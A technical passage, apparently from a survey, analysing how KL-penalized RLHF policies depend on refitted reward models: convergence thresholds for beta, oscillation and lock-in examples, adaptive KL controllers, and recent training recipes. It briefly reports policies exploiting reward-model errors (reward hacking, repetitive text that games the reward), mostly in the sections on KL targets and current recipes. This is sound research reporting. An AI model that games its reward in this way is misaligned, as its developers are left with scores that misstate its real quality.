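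The theory of the exact optimum does not predict the difference seen in the third run. The formula for the optimal policy applies to each prompt separately, so removing 200 prompts should leave the policy unchanged on all the others. If the difference was not noise, it must have come from the network's shared parameters, through which training on one prompt affects the responses to another. Xu offers a similar explanation, that the removed prompts may have affected how the model learned to weigh safety against helpfulness.

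### Reward and sensitivity rise together

For normally distributed rewards, the optimal policy's gain in proxy reward is σ²/beta. Since L = 1/(2 × beta),

gain = 2 × σ² × L

so doubling the gain doubles the sensitivity constant. With σ = 1, lowering beta from 1 to 0.1 raises the gain from 1 to 10 and L from 0.5 to 5.

Like beta, L depends on the scale of the reward, so comparing it across reward models can mislead. Expressing everything in standard deviations of the reward removes the problem:

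bound on the shift = ½ × (gain/σ) × (delta/σ)

If a policy has gained four standard deviations and a refit changes rewards by up to a tenth of a standard deviation, the policy shifts by at most 0.2. At a gain of eight standard deviations, the same refit can shift it by up to 0.4.

For other reward distributions, the exchange rate changes along the way. As 1/beta grows, the average reward rises at the rate Var(r), and L rises at the rate 1/2. Each additional unit of L therefore adds reward at the rate

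dE[r]/dL = 2 × Var(r)

where the variance is that of the current policy. This rate is constant for normal rewards and falls toward zero as a bounded reward saturates. With a fat upper tail it rises, at least for a while, because the variance grows as the policy moves into the tail.

### What a partly trained network changes

The constant 1/(2 × beta) describes the exact optimum, which training only approximates. The size of the error follows from the identity that proved the formula for the optimal policy: if a policy π falls short of the best possible objective by g, then KL(π ‖ π*) = g/beta. By Pinsker's inequality its total variation from the optimum is at most √(g/(2 × beta)). For two trained policies with shortfalls g₁ and g₂, the bound becomes

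total variation ≤ delta/(2 × beta) + √(g₁/(2 × beta)) + √(g₂/(2 × beta))

A shortfall of 0.01 in each run adds 0.45 to the bound at beta = 0.1 and 1.0 at beta = 0.02. These terms remain even when the reward does not change, so two runs on the same reward model may produce different policies. Zhang and colleagues show that an inexact policy also weakens the privacy guarantee, adding twice its largest log-ratio error to the privacy loss.

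More training does not necessarily remove the shortfall. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) studies a related problem in which the policy competes against itself for human preference under the same kind of KL penalty. When a network represents the policy, the objective is not convex in the network's parameters, and Tiapkin and colleagues cannot guarantee that training reaches the global optimum without further assumptions.

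Stopping early can also make a policy less sensitive to the reward. Two policies at divergences K₁ and K₂ from the same reference differ by at most √(K₁/2) + √(K₂/2) in total variation, whatever rewards they were trained on. Choi and colleagues measured their trained model at a divergence of 0.04 nats. The bound is 0.28 for two policies at that divergence. It reaches 1 when both are at half a nat, and is then uninformative because total variation can't exceed 1.

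The derivation also assumes a fixed reference. If the developer changes the reference along with the reward model, the log ratio of the policies gains an extra term, the log ratio of the two references. The exact optimum does not depend on where training starts, but a partly trained network still reflects its starting weights. Starting each round from the previous policy therefore acts somewhat like changing the reference, even if the penalty still measures distance from the original model.

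Finally, delta is the largest change in reward over every possible response, including strings that the policy has never produced, so sampling can only give a lower bound on it. Such strings can greatly change the exact optimum. At beta = 0.02, a response with a probability of one in a trillion whose reward rises by 0.6 becomes about 10 trillion times as likely relative to the others, and the new optimal policy produces it about 91% of the time. A training run that samples a few million responses would almost certainly never encounter it, and the trained policy would hardly change. Training is more likely to find such a response if similar but more common ones also score well, because the policy can then approach it in small steps.

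## The coefficient below which refitting is no longer guaranteed to converge

The refitting loop is guaranteed to converge if the policy's sensitivity to the reward model, multiplied by the reward model's sensitivity to the policy that produced its data, is less than one. The policy's sensitivity is at most 1/(2 × beta), so this bound guarantees convergence only when beta is greater than half the reward model's sensitivity.

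### The convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues proved the general result for a model with parameters θ. Each refit chooses the θ that minimizes the average loss on the latest data. The theorem uses three constants. The distribution sensitivity is the largest shift in the data per unit change in θ. It measures the shift by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The smoothness is the largest change in the gradient of the loss per unit change in a data point or in θ. The strong convexity is the smallest curvature of the loss in θ. (The original paper writes beta for the smoothness, which is unrelated to the KL coefficient.)

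Refitting converges to a single performatively stable point, whatever the starting model, if

distribution sensitivity < strong convexity / smoothness

The proof compares two deployed models that lie a distance d apart. The refit of each one minimizes the loss on its own data, so the gradient there is zero. Switching to the other model's data, which differ by at most sensitivity × d, changes the gradient by at most smoothness × sensitivity × d. Under strong convexity, a gradient of that size means that the new minimum is no further away than the gradient divided by the convexity. The two refitted models are therefore at most q × d apart, where

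q = distribution sensitivity × smoothness / strong convexity

If q is below 1, refitting is a contraction and Banach's theorem does the rest.

The value of q also determines how many rounds the developer needs. Cutting the distance to the stable point by a factor of 1,000 takes 10 rounds at q = 0.5, 66 at q = 0.9 and 688 at q = 0.99. At q = 0.9, 15 refits, about as many as Meta's chat model had, could still leave 21% of the initial distance, so the guarantee is of little practical use when q is close to 1.

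No weaker condition on these three constants would be enough. With a squared loss, the smoothness and strong convexity constants are equal, so the threshold for the sensitivity is 1. Suppose the outcome is always 1 + 2θ, which has a sensitivity of 2. Starting from 0, refitting gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, moving ever further from the stable point at −1. If the outcome is 1 + θ, which has a sensitivity of 1, no stable point exists and the parameter grows by 1 every round. Strong convexity is also necessary. Perdomo and colleagues give a loss that is linear in θ, for which refits alternate between −1 and 1 forever, however small the sensitivity.

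*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proved that the speed of convergence can't be improved either. For some problem that meets the assumptions, the distance shrinks no faster than q per round. Both results are for the worst case with given constants, so a particular loop may do much better.

### The threshold in beta

In RLHF, θ stands for the reward model's parameters, and the data come from the policy. Suppose a unit change in θ changes no response's reward by more than G. The optimal policy then shifts by at most G/(2 × beta) in total variation. If no two data points are more than D apart, the earth mover's distance is at most D times the total variation, so the distribution sensitivity is at most D × G/(2 × beta). Putting this into the theorem gives

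beta > D × G × smoothness / (2 × strong convexity)

This counts one response per data point. If each comparison contains two independent responses from the policy, the data can shift twice as far, and the required beta doubles.

A shorter form avoids the distances between data points. Let kappa, the refit sensitivity, be the largest change in the refitted reward per unit shift, in total variation, of the policy that produced the data. A policy shift of size s changes the refitted reward by at most kappa × s, which moves the next policy by at most kappa × s/(2 × beta). The loop is a contraction if

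kappa/(2 × beta) < 1

that is, if beta is greater than kappa/2. With kappa = 0.2, moving a tenth of the policy's probability changes no reward by more than 0.02, and beta must exceed 0.1. Kappa has the same units as the reward, so doubling all rewards doubles the threshold as well.

The threshold limits how much reward a developer can gain without losing the convergence guarantee. For normally distributed rewards the gain is σ²/beta, so it must stay below 2σ²/kappa. With σ = 1 and kappa = 0.5, the developer can lower beta almost to 0.25, for a gain of nearly 4 at a KL divergence of about 8 nats. If kappa is 2 instead, the gain must stay below 1 and the KL divergence below 0.5 nats.

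Bounds on kappa derived from general constants tend to be large. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, scaled so that each feature vector has length at most 1. The developer fits the weights to comparisons and adds a penalty of lambda/2 times their squared length, which makes the loss strongly convex with a constant of at least lambda. Each comparison contributes a vector of length at most 2 to the gradient, so swapping one comparison for another changes the contribution by at most 4. A policy shift of size s can change up to a share 2 × s of the comparisons. The gradient then moves by up to 8 × s and the rewards by up to 8 × s/lambda. Kappa is therefore at most 8/lambda, and any beta above 4/lambda guarantees convergence.

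However, the penalty also keeps the length of the weight vector below 2/lambda, so no two rewards differ by more than 4/lambda. If beta is above 4/lambda, the rewards divided by beta span less than 1. By Hoeffding's lemma, as before, the optimal policy then stays within an eighth of a nat of the reference, far below the 6 and 10 nats in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments. Real comparisons also add curvature, which lowers kappa, but a proof that relies only on lambda doesn't account for this.

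Finite data make the condition stricter. With enough samples in each round, Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence to a small neighborhood of the stable point, but only if the sensitivity is below half the usual threshold, which doubles the required beta. The number of samples the proof requires also grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, so this version of the theorem gives no usable sample size for text.

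### A loop with two answers

The simplest loop has one prompt and two answers, A and B, which the reference policy gives equally often. Let m be A's share of the responses minus B's. Suppose that labelers tire of whichever answer has become common, so that the refitted reward model gives A a lead of −c × m over B. The optimal policy for that lead has a new difference in shares of

m' = −tanh(c × m/(2 × beta))

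A policy shift of size s changes m by 2 × s and the lead by 2 × c × s. Splitting the change in the lead evenly between the two answers moves each reward by c × s, so kappa equals c. The general condition then requires c/(2 × beta) to be below 1. This ratio is also the steepest slope of the formula for m'.

With c = 1 the boundary is beta = 0.5. At beta = 0.6, a policy that starts by giving A 75% of the time moves to 30%, 66%, 37% and 61%, and closes in on an even split. At beta = 0.4 the swings grow until they repeat:

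| beta | c/(2 × beta) | A's share, starting from 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | settles at 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | settles at 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | approaches 50% very slowly; still alternates between about 56% and 44% after 100 rounds |
| 0.4 | 1.25 | ends up alternating between 85.5% and 14.5% |
| 0.2 | 2.50 | ends up alternating between 99.3% and 0.7% |

An even split is performatively stable at every beta, because refitting on it returns the same reward model. But below the boundary, any small disturbance moves the loop away from the even split. At beta = 0.4, a share of 50.5% is enough to start the oscillation, which takes about 20 rounds to reach its full size.

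The oscillation also makes each reward model overestimate the policy trained on it. If an even split counts as zero reward, then at beta = 0.4 each new policy scores about 0.25 on the reward model it was trained on. After deployment, the answer it gives most often becomes the common one, and it scores about −0.25 on the next reward model. A developer who looked only at the training scores would think every round had succeeded.

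### Lock-in

If the sign is reversed, so that labelers come to prefer the answer they see more often, the refitted lead is +c × m and the new difference in shares is tanh(c × m/(2 × beta)). The boundary is again beta = c/2. Above it, the loop still settles at an even split, but below it there are three performatively stable points. With c = 1 and beta = 0.4, A's share at these points is 14.5%, 50% or 85.5%. A loop that starts with A at 51% ends at 85.5%, and one that starts at 49% ends at 14.5%. Refitting converges in both cases, but a small difference in the starting share changes the result.

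Lock-in can preserve the worse answer. If labelers would rate B higher by 0.05 when both answers are equally common, the refitted lead of A is m − 0.05. At beta = 0.6, the loop always ends with B at about 61%. At beta = 0.4, a loop that starts with mostly A ends with A at about 79%. Checking whether the policy has stopped changing between rounds would not detect this, because the policy does stop changing.

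The guarantee is that the loop has exactly one stable point and converges to it. When beta falls below the threshold, the loop may have more than one stable point or may fail to converge. It still has at least one stable point if there are finitely many possible responses and kappa is finite, because one round is then a continuous map from policies to policies, and Brouwer's fixed point theorem ensures that some policy maps to itself. The squared-loss example above has no stable point because its parameter can grow without limit.

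Perdomo and colleagues also bound the distance between a stable model and one with the lowest loss after deployment. The distance is at most twice the product of the distribution sensitivity and the largest rate at which the loss changes with the data, divided by the strong convexity. Since the sensitivity bound is proportional to 1/beta, a higher beta lowers this maximum distance. The loss here measures prediction error, not the true reward.

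### Reinforcement learning in a changing environment

Other fields have theorems of the same form, in which a strong enough penalty makes a feedback loop converge but lowers reward somewhat. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) studies an agent whose deployed policy changes both its rewards and how its environment responds to its actions. A recommender system, for example, may change what its users want. In each round the agent finds the best policy for the environment that its previous policy produced.

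They describe a policy by how often it leads to each combination of state and action, with later steps discounted by a factor gamma. From the total reward they subtract lambda/2 times the sum of the squares of these frequencies. This is a quadratic penalty in place of a KL penalty, but they note that their results extend to other strongly convex penalties. Let e_r and e_p be the largest changes in the rewards and in the transition probabilities per unit change in the frequencies, and let S be the number of states. Repeated optimization converges if

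lambda > 12 × S^(3/2) × (2 × e_r + 5 × S × e_p) / (1 − gamma)⁴

The proof is harder than the one for prediction because a change in the transitions also changes which frequencies are possible. Mandal and colleagues therefore work with the dual problem, where they can apply a version of the earlier argument.

The theorem's constants are very large. With 10 states, gamma = 0.9 and fixed transitions, lambda must exceed about 7.6 million times e_r. Part of this comes from the proof, which can require a larger lambda than convergence needs. One of the paper's examples has a single state and two actions. Action a earns 1/2 − e × p and action b earns 1/2 + e × p, where p is the deployed policy's probability of choosing a. With gamma = 0, the theorem requires lambda above 24 × e. Solving the penalized problem directly gives a new p of 1/2 − e × p/lambda, which converges whenever lambda is above e.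 When lambda is below e, p ends up alternating between 0 and 1/2.

A larger penalty also moves the stable policy further from the one the agent would choose without it. Without the penalty, the stable policy never chooses action a. At lambda = 24 × e, the loop settles on a policy that chooses action a 48% of the time, almost the even split that the penalty favors. In the environment this policy creates, always choosing action b would earn 0.46 × e more.

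### Large games

A mean-field game describes a very large number of identical agents by a single representative agent, who responds to the distribution of all the others. One can look for an equilibrium by repeatedly computing the best policy against the current distribution, then the new distribution that results when every agent adopts that policy. Cui and Koeppl (2021) showed in *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this procedure is almost never a contraction when the numbers of states and actions are finite. If the agent always picks from a finite set of optimal policies, the map from one distribution to the next either is constant or has jumps, which occur at ties between policies, as they do for an unpenalized language model.

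Their remedy is the KL-penalized objective used in RLHF, with a fixed prior policy as the reference. They call the coefficient the temperature. Above a certain temperature, the map is a contraction, so the iteration converges. As the temperature approaches zero, the resulting equilibria become as good as those of the original game. A developer therefore needs a temperature high enough for convergence and low enough for a good equilibrium, but for some games no such temperature exists.

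Their introductory game has the same structure as the two-answer loop. Agents go left or right, and each receives a penalty proportional to the number who made the same choice. With a uniform prior, this gives c = 1, so the boundary is a temperature of 0.5. In the version they tested, the penalty for going right is twice as large. Their theorem guarantees convergence above a temperature of 1, but they observed it at temperatures as low as about 0.7.

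Most of that gap comes from the proof. The part of a reward change that both actions share cancels, and leaving it out lowers the guaranteed threshold to 0.75. Calculating the slope at the equilibrium directly puts the true boundary at about 0.73. Even at a temperature of 0.75, the penalty keeps the loop away from the exact equilibrium, so it settles with 58% of agents going left instead of 67%.

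The theorem's general formula would be useless for a language model because it grows with the square of the number of actions and the square of the ratio of the largest to the smallest prior probability, and that ratio is enormous for tokens. The bound 1/(2 × beta) depends on neither quantity, so using it in the proof would remove both factors.

Cui and Koeppl measure the quality of an equilibrium by its exploitability, the extra reward one agent could earn by deviating while all others keep to their policy. In an epidemic game, agents decide over 50 steps whether to go out or keep their distance. As the temperature fell, the iteration took longer to converge, and at low enough temperatures it cycled instead. The lowest average exploitability with a fixed uniform prior was about 0.281, and updating the prior between runs reduced it to about 0.068. Policies in the cycling range were sometimes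 less exploitable than the converged ones, but there was no way to know in advance when to stop the iteration.

The hardest test was a game in which taxis choose between two regions and cause jams where they gather. The uniform prior was very poor, with an exploitability of about 35, because most situations require one specific action. No temperature tried gave both convergence and a good policy, and the taxis kept switching between the regions. The algorithm estimated action values with a neural network. In a smaller game, this method needed a higher temperature to converge than exact computation did, so training noise may raise the coefficient that a real loop needs to converge.

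### Refinements since 2023

The theorem for prediction requires a loss that is strongly convex in the model's parameters, which rules out neural networks and so nearly all reward models in use. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) replaces this requirement with convexity in the model's predictions. The Bradley–Terry loss satisfies this condition if the gaps between scores are bounded. Its curvature in the gap falls from 0.25 when two responses tie to 0.045 at a gap of 3, so the smallest curvature depends on how confident the reward model becomes. If the set of functions the network can represent is not convex, the paper proves convergence only to a small neighborhood of the stable point.

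In exchange, they need a stricter measure of how the data respond, the chi-squared divergence. It is infinite if one model's data include cases that never occur under the other. Optimal KL-penalized policies avoid this because they give positive probability to exactly the same responses as the reference. For a small refit, the square root of the divergence between the old and new policies is about the standard deviation of the reward change divided by beta. The convergence condition therefore still sets a minimum beta, but this minimum depends more on typical reward changes than on the largest one.

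Khorsandi and colleagues removed an unnecessary constant from this condition and proved that the new threshold is tight: above it, refitting fails to converge on some problem. They also showed that convergence can extend past the new threshold, up to 1.155 times the old one, if each refit uses an equal mix of the data from the last two rounds. They proved results for longer averages too, but two rounds gave the best bound.

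In the two-answer loop, averaging the last two rounds helps against oscillation but not against lock-in. When labelers tire of common answers, averaging lowers the boundary for small disturbances from beta = 0.5 to beta = 0.25, because the swings in consecutive rounds partly cancel. In lock-in, consecutive rounds lean the same way, so the boundary stays at 0.5.

*Beyond Nominal Equilibria* (Jeloka, Ganguly and Tsiotras, 2026) extends the contraction results to games among several populations, each guarding against the worst behavior of the others. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) extends them to agents that optimize their long-run average reward, and gives an explicit temperature above which the iteration converges. Its bound on the policy's reaction has the same constant as the bound for KL-penalized language models,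 including the gain from ignoring a change common to all actions.

They also require the influence of the environment's past to fade faster than the environment responds to the population, which no choice of temperature can ensure on its own. In the refitting loop described so far, all feedback passes through the policy, so a high enough beta always makes the loop converge if kappa is finite. If labelers' tastes carried over from one round to the next, part of the feedback would bypass the policy, and raising beta might not be enough.

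In a worked example, users of a network choose between a reliable route and a cheap one. The threshold temperature is 0.793, and Akbaş and colleagues ran the iteration at 2. It converged in 20 rounds to a nearly random policy, which takes the reliable route 47% or 48% of the time, depending on the state of the connection. They report that earlier work also found that the guarantees require heavy regularization, which biases the equilibrium. For games of fixed length, one available condition also requires stronger regularization as the number of steps grows.

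If each round adds an error of e to a contraction with factor q, refitting stops short of the stable point, and its distance from that point levels off at no more than e/(1 − q). Akbaş and colleagues prove a bound of this form for learning from samples. With an error of 0.05 per round, the bound is 0.1 at q = 0.5 and 0.5 at q = 0.9. Lowering beta toward the threshold raises q, so refitting loses precision well before the guarantee is lost.

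### Below the threshold

A loop may converge even when beta is far below kappa/2. The threshold is based on the largest possible reaction at every step, but convergence near a stable point depends only on the reaction there. In the two-answer loop, the slope at a stable point is 2 × c × P(A) × P(B)/beta, where P(A) and P(B) are the two answers' shares. The slope is largest at an even split and close to zero when one answer dominates.

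Suppose A is clearly better, with a refitted lead of 2 − m, and beta is 0.2. Kappa is still 1, so kappa/(2 × beta) is 2.5, well outside the guarantee. The loop still settles within a few rounds from any start, because the lead never falls below 1. It settles with A at about 99.4%, where the slope is only 0.06. If the lead is 0.5 − m instead, it can fall to zero, the slope at the fixed point is about 2.2, and the loop oscillates. When one kappa is used for all prompts, the most sensitive prompt determines its value, so a few near-ties can cost the loop its guarantee even if most prompts would settle.

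Simulations by Perdomo and colleagues also converged outside the guaranteed range. They took about 18,000 records from a credit-scoring dataset and let applicants adjust three of ten features in response to a bank's model. The strong convexity was about 0.054 and the smoothness at least 2, so the theorem covers only sensitivities below 0.027. Of the values they tested, only 0.01 was that low. Refitting converged within a few rounds for small sensitivities and diverged for large ones. A variant that takes one gradient step per round instead of refitting fully also converged when the sensitivity was small, even though none of the tested sensitivities satisfied the theorem for that variant.

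A developer who doesn't know kappa can still check for problems by measuring how far the policy moves in each round. If the shifts grow from round to round by more than noise would explain, the loop is outside the guaranteed range. Shrinking shifts are weaker evidence that the loop is inside it, because a loop that is locking in also slows down. To detect lock-in, the developer would have to run the loop again from a different starting policy and see whether it ends at the same policy.

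## Fixed coefficients, adaptive controllers and rising KL targets

The convergence guarantee requires beta to stay above half of kappa, the refit sensitivity. A developer who fixes beta and knows kappa can check this condition. Other developers set a target KL divergence for the policy and let an adaptive controller raise or lower beta during training to hold it. Beta then depends on the target and the rewards, and it can fall below the threshold without anyone deciding to lower it.

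### How the controller works

Ziegler and colleagues used a controller because runs with the same beta but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. At each update the controller computes

error = clip((K − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2)

new beta = beta × (1 + 0.1 × error)

The first line computes the error, which is the gap between the current divergence and the target as a fraction of the target. Clipping limits the error to between -0.2 and 0.2, so a divergence 50% below the target has the same effect as one 20% below it. The second line multiplies the error by a gain of 0.1 and changes beta by that proportion, at most 2% per update. Beta rises when the policy has moved too far from the reference, so that the penalty pulls it back, and falls when the policy is too close. At the maximum rate, beta halves in about 34 updates and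 doubles in about 35.

Each change starts from the current beta, so the changes accumulate, and beta stops changing only when the divergence equals the target. This removes the differences between seeds but makes the controller prone to overshooting. The divergence is zero at the start of training, so the controller begins lowering beta immediately, even if the initial value was right and the policy has not had time to move. If the policy takes 100 updates to approach its target, beta can fall to 13% of its initial value in that time. The policy then goes past the target, and beta has to rise again.

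*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a PPO run in which something similar seems to have happened. The run used a KL controller that started at beta = 0.05, and reward began to drop midway. The paper attributes the drop to the policy moving so far from the original that the penalty outweighed the reward. Without any KL control, PPO reached a higher reward at a much higher divergence.

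### Raising the target

Suppose a developer raises the target from 6 to 24 nats to gain more reward. The policy is now 75% below its target, so the error is clipped to −0.2 and beta shrinks by 2% per update. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, it settles at

beta = σ/√(2 × target)

which is 0.29σ for a target of 6 nats and 0.14σ for 24. Quadrupling the target therefore halves beta and doubles both the gain in proxy reward and the policy sensitivity constant, L. If the policy kept up with every change in beta, the divergence would reach 19 nats after 29 updates. The error would then no longer be clipped, the steps would become smaller, and the divergence would come within 2% of the target after about 40 updates.

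Substituting the settled beta into the condition for convergence gives the highest target that the guarantee allows:

target < 2 × σ²/kappa²

With kappa = 0.5σ, the limit on the KL target is 8 nats. A target of 6 nats gives a contraction factor of 0.87, so refitting converges slowly. At 24 nats, the factor is 1.73 and convergence is no longer guaranteed.

### Constant divergence, changing sensitivity

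Sensitivity can change even when the controller holds the divergence constant. The optimal policy depends only on the ratio of reward to beta, so if a refit shrinks all reward differences to a quarter of their size, the controller restores the old divergence by cutting beta to a quarter, which quadruples L. Noisier labels can shrink the differences this much. If people used to prefer one response over another 73% of the time and now prefer it 56% of the time, the fitted reward gap between the two falls from 1 to 0.25.

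Only the sensitivity relative to the spread of the rewards stays the same. For normal rewards, σ × L = √(target/2), so a refit that changes rewards by up to delta can shift the policy in total variation by at most

√(target/2) × delta/σ

The first factor is 1.7 at 6 nats and 3.5 at 24 nats. The bound stays the same if the refit's errors shrink in proportion to the reward differences, but errors from having few labels may not shrink. With delta fixed at 0.05 and a target of 6 nats, the bound rises from 0.09 to 0.35 as σ falls from 1 to 0.25.

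Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward model to have a variance of 1 over the reference policy's outputs, which prevents the overall spread of rewards from shrinking. But if labelers see less difference between responses, normalization magnifies the reward model's errors along with the differences. Delta then grows while beta stays constant, which has the same effect on the policy.

Some KL targets can't be reached. On prompts with two equally likely answers, for example, the divergence can't exceed 0.69 nats. If the target were 1 nat, the controller would lower beta by 2% at every update, and after 1,000 updates beta would be about two billionths of its initial value. L would grow without limit as training continued, while the policy hardly changed.

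A controller also links prompts that are otherwise separate. Suppose all prompts have σ = 1, the target is an average of 6 nats, and a refit then doubles σ on half of the prompts. To hold the average, the controller raises beta from 0.29 to 0.46, and the divergence on the other half falls from 6 nats to 2.4, although their rewards did not change. The convergence proof assumes a fixed beta, so it does not cover this additional feedback.

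Standard GRPO can remove the limit on sensitivity even with a fixed coefficient. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With two possible answers, a reward difference of 0.001 then moves the policy as much as a difference of 1, and a refit that reverses the difference reverses the update at full strength. The reports on two reasoning models, *Olmo 3* (2025) and *Aryabhata 2* (2026), describe leaving out this division. *Olmo 3* does so because the division gives extra weight to questions that are too easy or too hard, rather than to limit sensitivity.

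### Penalty, floor or hard limit

A developer can also impose a hard limit, maximizing reward while keeping the policy's divergence below a given value. With two equally likely answers and a limit of 0.37 nats, the best policy gives the higher-scoring answer 90% of the time, however small its lead. If refitting the reward model moves a lead of 0.001 from A to B, the policy shifts by 0.8 in total variation, or 800 per unit of reward change, and a smaller lead makes this ratio larger. A limit on the average divergence over many prompts is less abrupt, because a near tie on one prompt hardly affects the beta that all of them share.

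A controller can also have a floor on beta. L is then at most 1/(2 × floor), and the target becomes an upper limit that the settled policy might not reach. The next table compares the methods for normally distributed rewards. All start at σ = 1, with a divergence of 6 nats, L = 1.7 and a proxy gain of 3.5, and σ then falls to 0.25.

| Method | beta | KL divergence (nats) | L | Gain in proxy reward |
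|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed beta | 0.29 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.22 |
| KL target or hard limit of 6 nats | 0.07 | 6 | 6.9 | 0.87 |
| KL target of 6 nats, beta at least 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 0.42 |

When the reward model gives responses more similar scores, a policy trained with a fixed beta moves back toward the reference, while one trained with a KL target stays at the same distance by lowering beta, which makes it more sensitive to the remaining score differences. Once beta reaches its floor, raising the target further has no effect on reward or sensitivity.

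Kwa and colleagues raise a separate objection to KL targets and hard limits, which applies when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. They suspect that optimizing at a fixed divergence would then leave true reward close to the reference policy's. At a fixed divergence, the policy can score higher by making its exploits of the reward model more extreme, as long as it either uses them less often or lowers the real quality of its responses. When the proxy score is already large, the policy loses less by giving up quality. This argument comes from a toy model, and the reward models they tested appeared to have light tails.

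### Coefficients in current recipes

Adaptive controllers have largely gone out of use. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert traces the idea to the original 2017 PPO paper, which included a variant that doubled or halved the coefficient to keep the KL near a target. TRL, a widely used training library, once included the controller of Ziegler and colleagues, but its developers removed it in a rewrite. Lambert says current practice is to use a small fixed coefficient or, in many recipes for reasoning models, no KL term.

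Published KL coefficients are small. The open-instruct training code uses 0.05. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports 0.01, with the initial checkpoint as the reference. This value gives a bound on L of 50, and the guarantee would require kappa to be below 0.02. Ziegler and colleagues used fixed values of 0.1 and 0.03 for summarization. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) started an adaptive controller at 0.2 to 0.4 and discarded any run whose final divergence exceeded 20, because such runs tended to produce repetitive text that exploited the reward.

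The same coefficient can also have different effects in different code. Training software estimates the divergence from sampled tokens, and the developer can either subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared these choices. Subtracting the plain log ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient on average, and it performed best on the training task and on other tasks. Raising beta lowered performance. Training was also stable with a different estimator added to the loss, but at each token that estimator's gradient is that of the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), instead of the standard KL(π ‖ π_ref).

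The forward penalty changes how sensitive the policy is to reward. If a response is treated as a single choice, the best policy under this penalty is π(y) = beta × π_ref(y)/(c − r(y)), where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference policy gives one of two answers once in 10,000 times and the trained policy gives it once in 10. A small change in reward can then shift the policy by 1.6/beta per unit of reward, over three times the bound of 1/(2 × beta). A published coefficient therefore determines L only if the penalty is the one in the standard objective.

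### Reasoning training without a KL term

Several developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the report on a large open-weight model, gives no reason for the choice. Its successor, *GLM-5* (2026), gives faster improvement as the aim. *Olmo 3* describes omitting the penalty as common practice because it allows less restricted updates, and reports that the omission led to neither overoptimization nor instability. *Aryabhata 2* was trained without the penalty because the policy and the reference model together did not fit in the memory of two H100 GPUs.

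Unlike in RLHF, the reward in reasoning training often comes from a program that checks a final answer or runs tests, and that program does not change when the policy does. Kappa is then zero and there is no refitting loop to destabilize, so dropping the KL penalty does not remove this stability guarantee. The reasoning stage of *GLM-5* also uses judge models for some tasks. Refitting a judge on the policy's outputs would make kappa positive, and no guarantee would hold at beta = 0.

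Without a penalty, the divergence does not necessarily grow very large. Lambert shows a 7-billion-parameter run at beta = 0 in which the divergence rose and then fluctuated over about a million training episodes while the reward climbed. Lambert also describes, in *Regularization*, a finding by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) that among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach those closest to the starting model. This tendency of the training process does not bound L.

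A very small coefficient also produces different results from no KL penalty. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyzes training as beta approaches zero, on problems that a model can solve by several strategies. Suppose two strategies always succeed, all others fail, and the starting model uses the two on 30% and 20% of attempts. As beta approaches zero, the optimal policy uses them 60% and 40% of the time, because equal rewards preserve their ratio in the starting model. Without the penalty, according to the paper, training collapses to the valid strategy that was most likely at the start.

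Those who keep the KL term mostly want to prevent collapse. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO with beta = 0 collapsed when the reward came only at the end of a task, and its error rose during training, so the paper's GRPO baseline used a coefficient of 0.04. That penalty measures the distance from the policy that generated the current batch. It slows each step but does not bound L, because the policy can still drift any distance from where it started over many batches. *A Comedy of Estimators* tested asynchronous training, where the responses come from slightly outdated versions of the policy. On an arithmetic puzzle, training was unstable without a KL penalty, and two ways of applying one kept it stable.

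In developing TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a command-line terminal, Lambert and coauthors found that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. They therefore set beta to 0 in the final recipe. Lambert argues that training on long tasks with many tool calls fails mainly because the policy drifts from the one that generated the data, rather than from the starting model. Newer recipes therefore restrict individual updates. *GLM-5*, for example, ignores any token whose probability differs by more than a factor of two between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them.

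### Schedules that lower beta

Published schedules that lower beta during a run are rare, and ones that raise an explicit KL target are even harder to find. One clear example of lowering beta is *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries. It sets beta to 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and zero after that, so the bound on L rises from 100 to 500 and then disappears. The schedule improved accuracy by about 2% over a run with no penalty. Entropy, a measure of how varied the outputs are, fell from 0.40 to 0.20 with the schedule and to 0.10 without the penalty. The comparison doesn't include a run with beta fixed at 0.005, so the gain may come entirely from the early penalty rather than the later decay.

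*KDRL* (2025) lowers the coefficient by a fixed amount per step until it reaches a floor, which worked better overall than the constant values tried. Its penalty measures distance from a stronger teacher model, so training begins with imitation and gradually gives more weight to reward. The bound on L is the same for any fixed reference, and the floor keeps the bound finite.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested an RLHF schedule that divided beta by the current iteration number. For normally distributed rewards, this amounts to a KL target that rises with the square of that number, for instance from 6 nats to 24 and then 54, while L doubles and then triples. The schedule clearly beat a fixed beta but did not match reference resets, which restart the penalty from the current policy.

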